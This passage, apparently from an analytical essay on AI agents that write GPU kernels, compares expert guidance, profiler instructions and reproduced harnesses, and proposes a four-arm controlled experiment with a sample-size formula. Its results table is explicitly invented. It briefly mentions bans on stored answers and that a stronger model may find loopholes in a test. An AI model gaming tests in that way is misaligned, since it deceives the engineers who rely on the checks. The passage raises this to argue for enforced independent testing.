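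| The instruction and a skill for reading profiler reports | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| A two-agent workflow | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.36 |

The simplest addition, telling the agent to use the profiler, worked best and made its kernels 19 to 30% faster. Adding a specially written skill for reading the profiler's reports reduced that gain. The two-agent workflow helped on sparse attention but reduced speed on the backward pass by more than a third. A link to KDA's collection of production code had no consistent benefit.

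The improvement with the profiler instruction is a little strange, because the goal-only agent had used the profiler without being told to in the runs that Chen and colleagues describe in detail. The instruction may have made the agent profile earlier or more often, or the improvement may have been due to chance. When Wang and colleagues ran the same automatic agent five times on the same 50 tasks, its average speedup varied from 1.19 to 1.42. Results on a single kernel probably vary more, so three improvements in three tries are promising but need repeating.

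The reproduced harness is the weakest part of the study. KDA's general workflow and base prompts are public, but the full configuration behind version 0.5 is not. On nine shapes, KDA's released kernels average 1.29 times the speed of the references, while those from the reproduction with Fable 5.1 average 0.91 times. Nobody outside the lab knows which model produced the released kernels or how much computing it used, so the harness may not be the cause of the gap. Still, the original harness could easily be better than the reproduction, which tied with a short prompt. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the harness's technical knowledge from the effect of how it organises work on many shapes.

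### Why both results can be right

Baidu's team found a large benefit from expert guidance, but Chen and colleagues found almost none on single shapes. These results conflict less than they seem to.

Baidu's guided agents ran mainly on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than any model in Chen and colleagues' tests. Given only a goal, even Opus 4.8 wrote kernels that ran about half as fast as the references. For a model at that level, a good reference kernel or a hint about the bottleneck can help a lot. Fable 5.1 can work out much of the same information by itself. Similarly, Hari and colleagues' steering method helped GPT-5 but not GPT-5.2.

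The tasks also differed. Baidu's kernels had to perform well across 19 to 128 workloads per operation. Expert-built machinery also helped on a task of this kind set by Chen and colleagues, but by a factor of 1.37 rather than four. Baidu's short automatic searches could explain much of the remaining difference.

Expert guidance includes two kinds of help. Some of it is meant to make the kernel faster, such as a reference kernel or advice to try another memory layout. The rest keeps the result acceptable, such as a fixed test or a ban on stored answers. A stronger model needs less of the first kind, but even a model that knows every optimisation can't know how much error the company's customers will tolerate. A stronger model may also be better at finding loopholes in a test.

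Li and colleagues reached much the same division at Databricks. They found that agents write better kernels when free to explore, and that a strict outer system should decide what ships. Their first version kept a large store of lessons from earlier runs. On one long run, fetching and sorting those lessons used most of the tokens without improving the next kernels. They cut the store down to short notes that name a situation and an action. Testing became the slow step, because agents working in parallel could draft kernels faster than the team could test them properly on real GPUs. This is the team's own account of one system, with no controlled comparison, but it fits the ablations well.

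A speed table shows almost none of the benefit of enforced tests, because rejecting a wrong kernel doesn't make a correct one faster. The benefit appears in the failure rate, and four of Fable 5.1's 26 goal-only kernels on the less-studied operations failed an independent retest.

### A test with four arms

None of these studies separates the kinds of control that an expert can use. A better experiment would have four arms, each keeping everything in the previous one and adding something:

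- *Goal only.* The agent gets the objective and the full list of requirements, and builds its own tests.
- *Enforced constraints.* Software now rejects any candidate that breaks a checkable requirement or fails a fixed test.
- *Review of reasons.* Before starting a new design, the agent writes a full rationale. The engineer may approve it or send it back for evidence, but may not suggest an alternative.
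- *Steering.* The engineer may also propose directions, supply references and change the programming language.

Every arm has to get the same written requirements. Otherwise the goal-only agent would fail for breaking rules it was never given. The review arm bans suggestions because an engineer who replies "no, try smaller tiles" is steering the agent.

The model, GPUs, workloads and token budget should be the same in every run. The team should stop the agent's clock while the agent waits for an expert's answer, but record the delay. Half the tasks should require a kernel for one input shape and half a kernel for all shapes, since the effect of guidance may differ. The operations should be new if possible, because a model may have learned the published contest kernels during training.

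An engineer who has seen a very good kernel in one arm will steer the next agent towards it, a problem that agents themselves don't cause. So each engineer should work on an operation in only one arm, chosen at random. Whoever runs the final tests shouldn't know which arm a kernel came from.

The number of runs depends on how small a benefit the team wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speed ratio between matched runs, detecting a true ratio of r four times out of five takes roughly

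n = (2.8 × s ÷ ln r)²

matched pairs, at the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues' 12 single-shape comparisons give an s of about 0.22. With that much variation, detecting a 10% improvement takes about 40 pairs. A 25% improvement takes about ten, allowing a few extra for the small sample.

The comparison also has to account for what else the money spent on the expert's time could buy. Wang and colleagues' typical single run averaged 1.39, but taking the best of five runs for each kernel raised the average to 1.62 with no human help. An engineer whose guidance adds 10% may therefore not be worth hiring if the same money would pay for several more runs. The team can check this without a fifth arm by repeating each task and picking the best of several runs afterwards.

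### Reading the results

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are based on eight tasks with five runs each in every arm, compute costs of $350 a run and engineering costs of $100 an hour.

| Arm | Passed independent tests | Speedup if passed | Delivered speedup | Requirements met | Expert hours per run | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 32 of 40 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 78% | 0.5 | $350 |
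| Enforced constraints | 39 of 40 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 96% | 2 | $350 |
| Review of reasons | 39 of 40 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 97% | 6 | $350 |
| Steering | 39 of 40 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 97% | 9 | $350 |
| *Enforced constraints, best of three runs* | *All* | *1.43* | *1.43* | *97%* | *2* | *$1,050* |

Among successful kernels, the average speedup was slightly lower with constraints, at 1.36 against 1.40. The delivered speedup was slightly higher with constraints because eight goal-only runs produced nothing usable. Both differences are about 3%, too small for 40 pairs to establish. The constraints took an extra hour and a half of work, and their clear benefits in this table are seven fewer failures and far better control.

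Reviewing the agent's reasons took four more hours per run and barely changed the kernels' speed, so it would not be worthwhile for speed alone. But it may have taught the engineer something useful for repairs, which none of these columns measures. To test this, the team could add a follow-up task in which the engineer changes each kernel without the agent's help, and compare how long it takes.

Steering raised the delivered speedup from 1.36 to 1.48, or about 9%, which is just below what 40 pairs can reliably detect. Review and steering together took seven more hours than enforced constraints alone, which cost $700. Two more runs (last row) would also have cost $700 and raised the speedup to 1.43, which makes the gain from steering look less impressive. A company with spare GPUs and a busy engineer would reasonably choose the extra runs.

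The average could also mislead. If steering added 2% on single-shape tasks and 16% on tasks that covered all shapes, the average gain would still be 9%. The legal company needs a kernel that handles 40 workloads, so only the second figure would matter to it.

At these invented rates, the full experiment would take 700 hours of engineers' time and $56,000 of compute, and the answer might change with the next model, so it suits a chip maker or a research group. A small team can learn something with much less time and money by starting one goal-only run alongside each guided project, with the same model and token budget, and putting both kernels through the same final tests. If the goal-only kernels consistently pass and come within a few percent of the guided kernels' speed, the engineer can stop steering the agent but keep the constraints.
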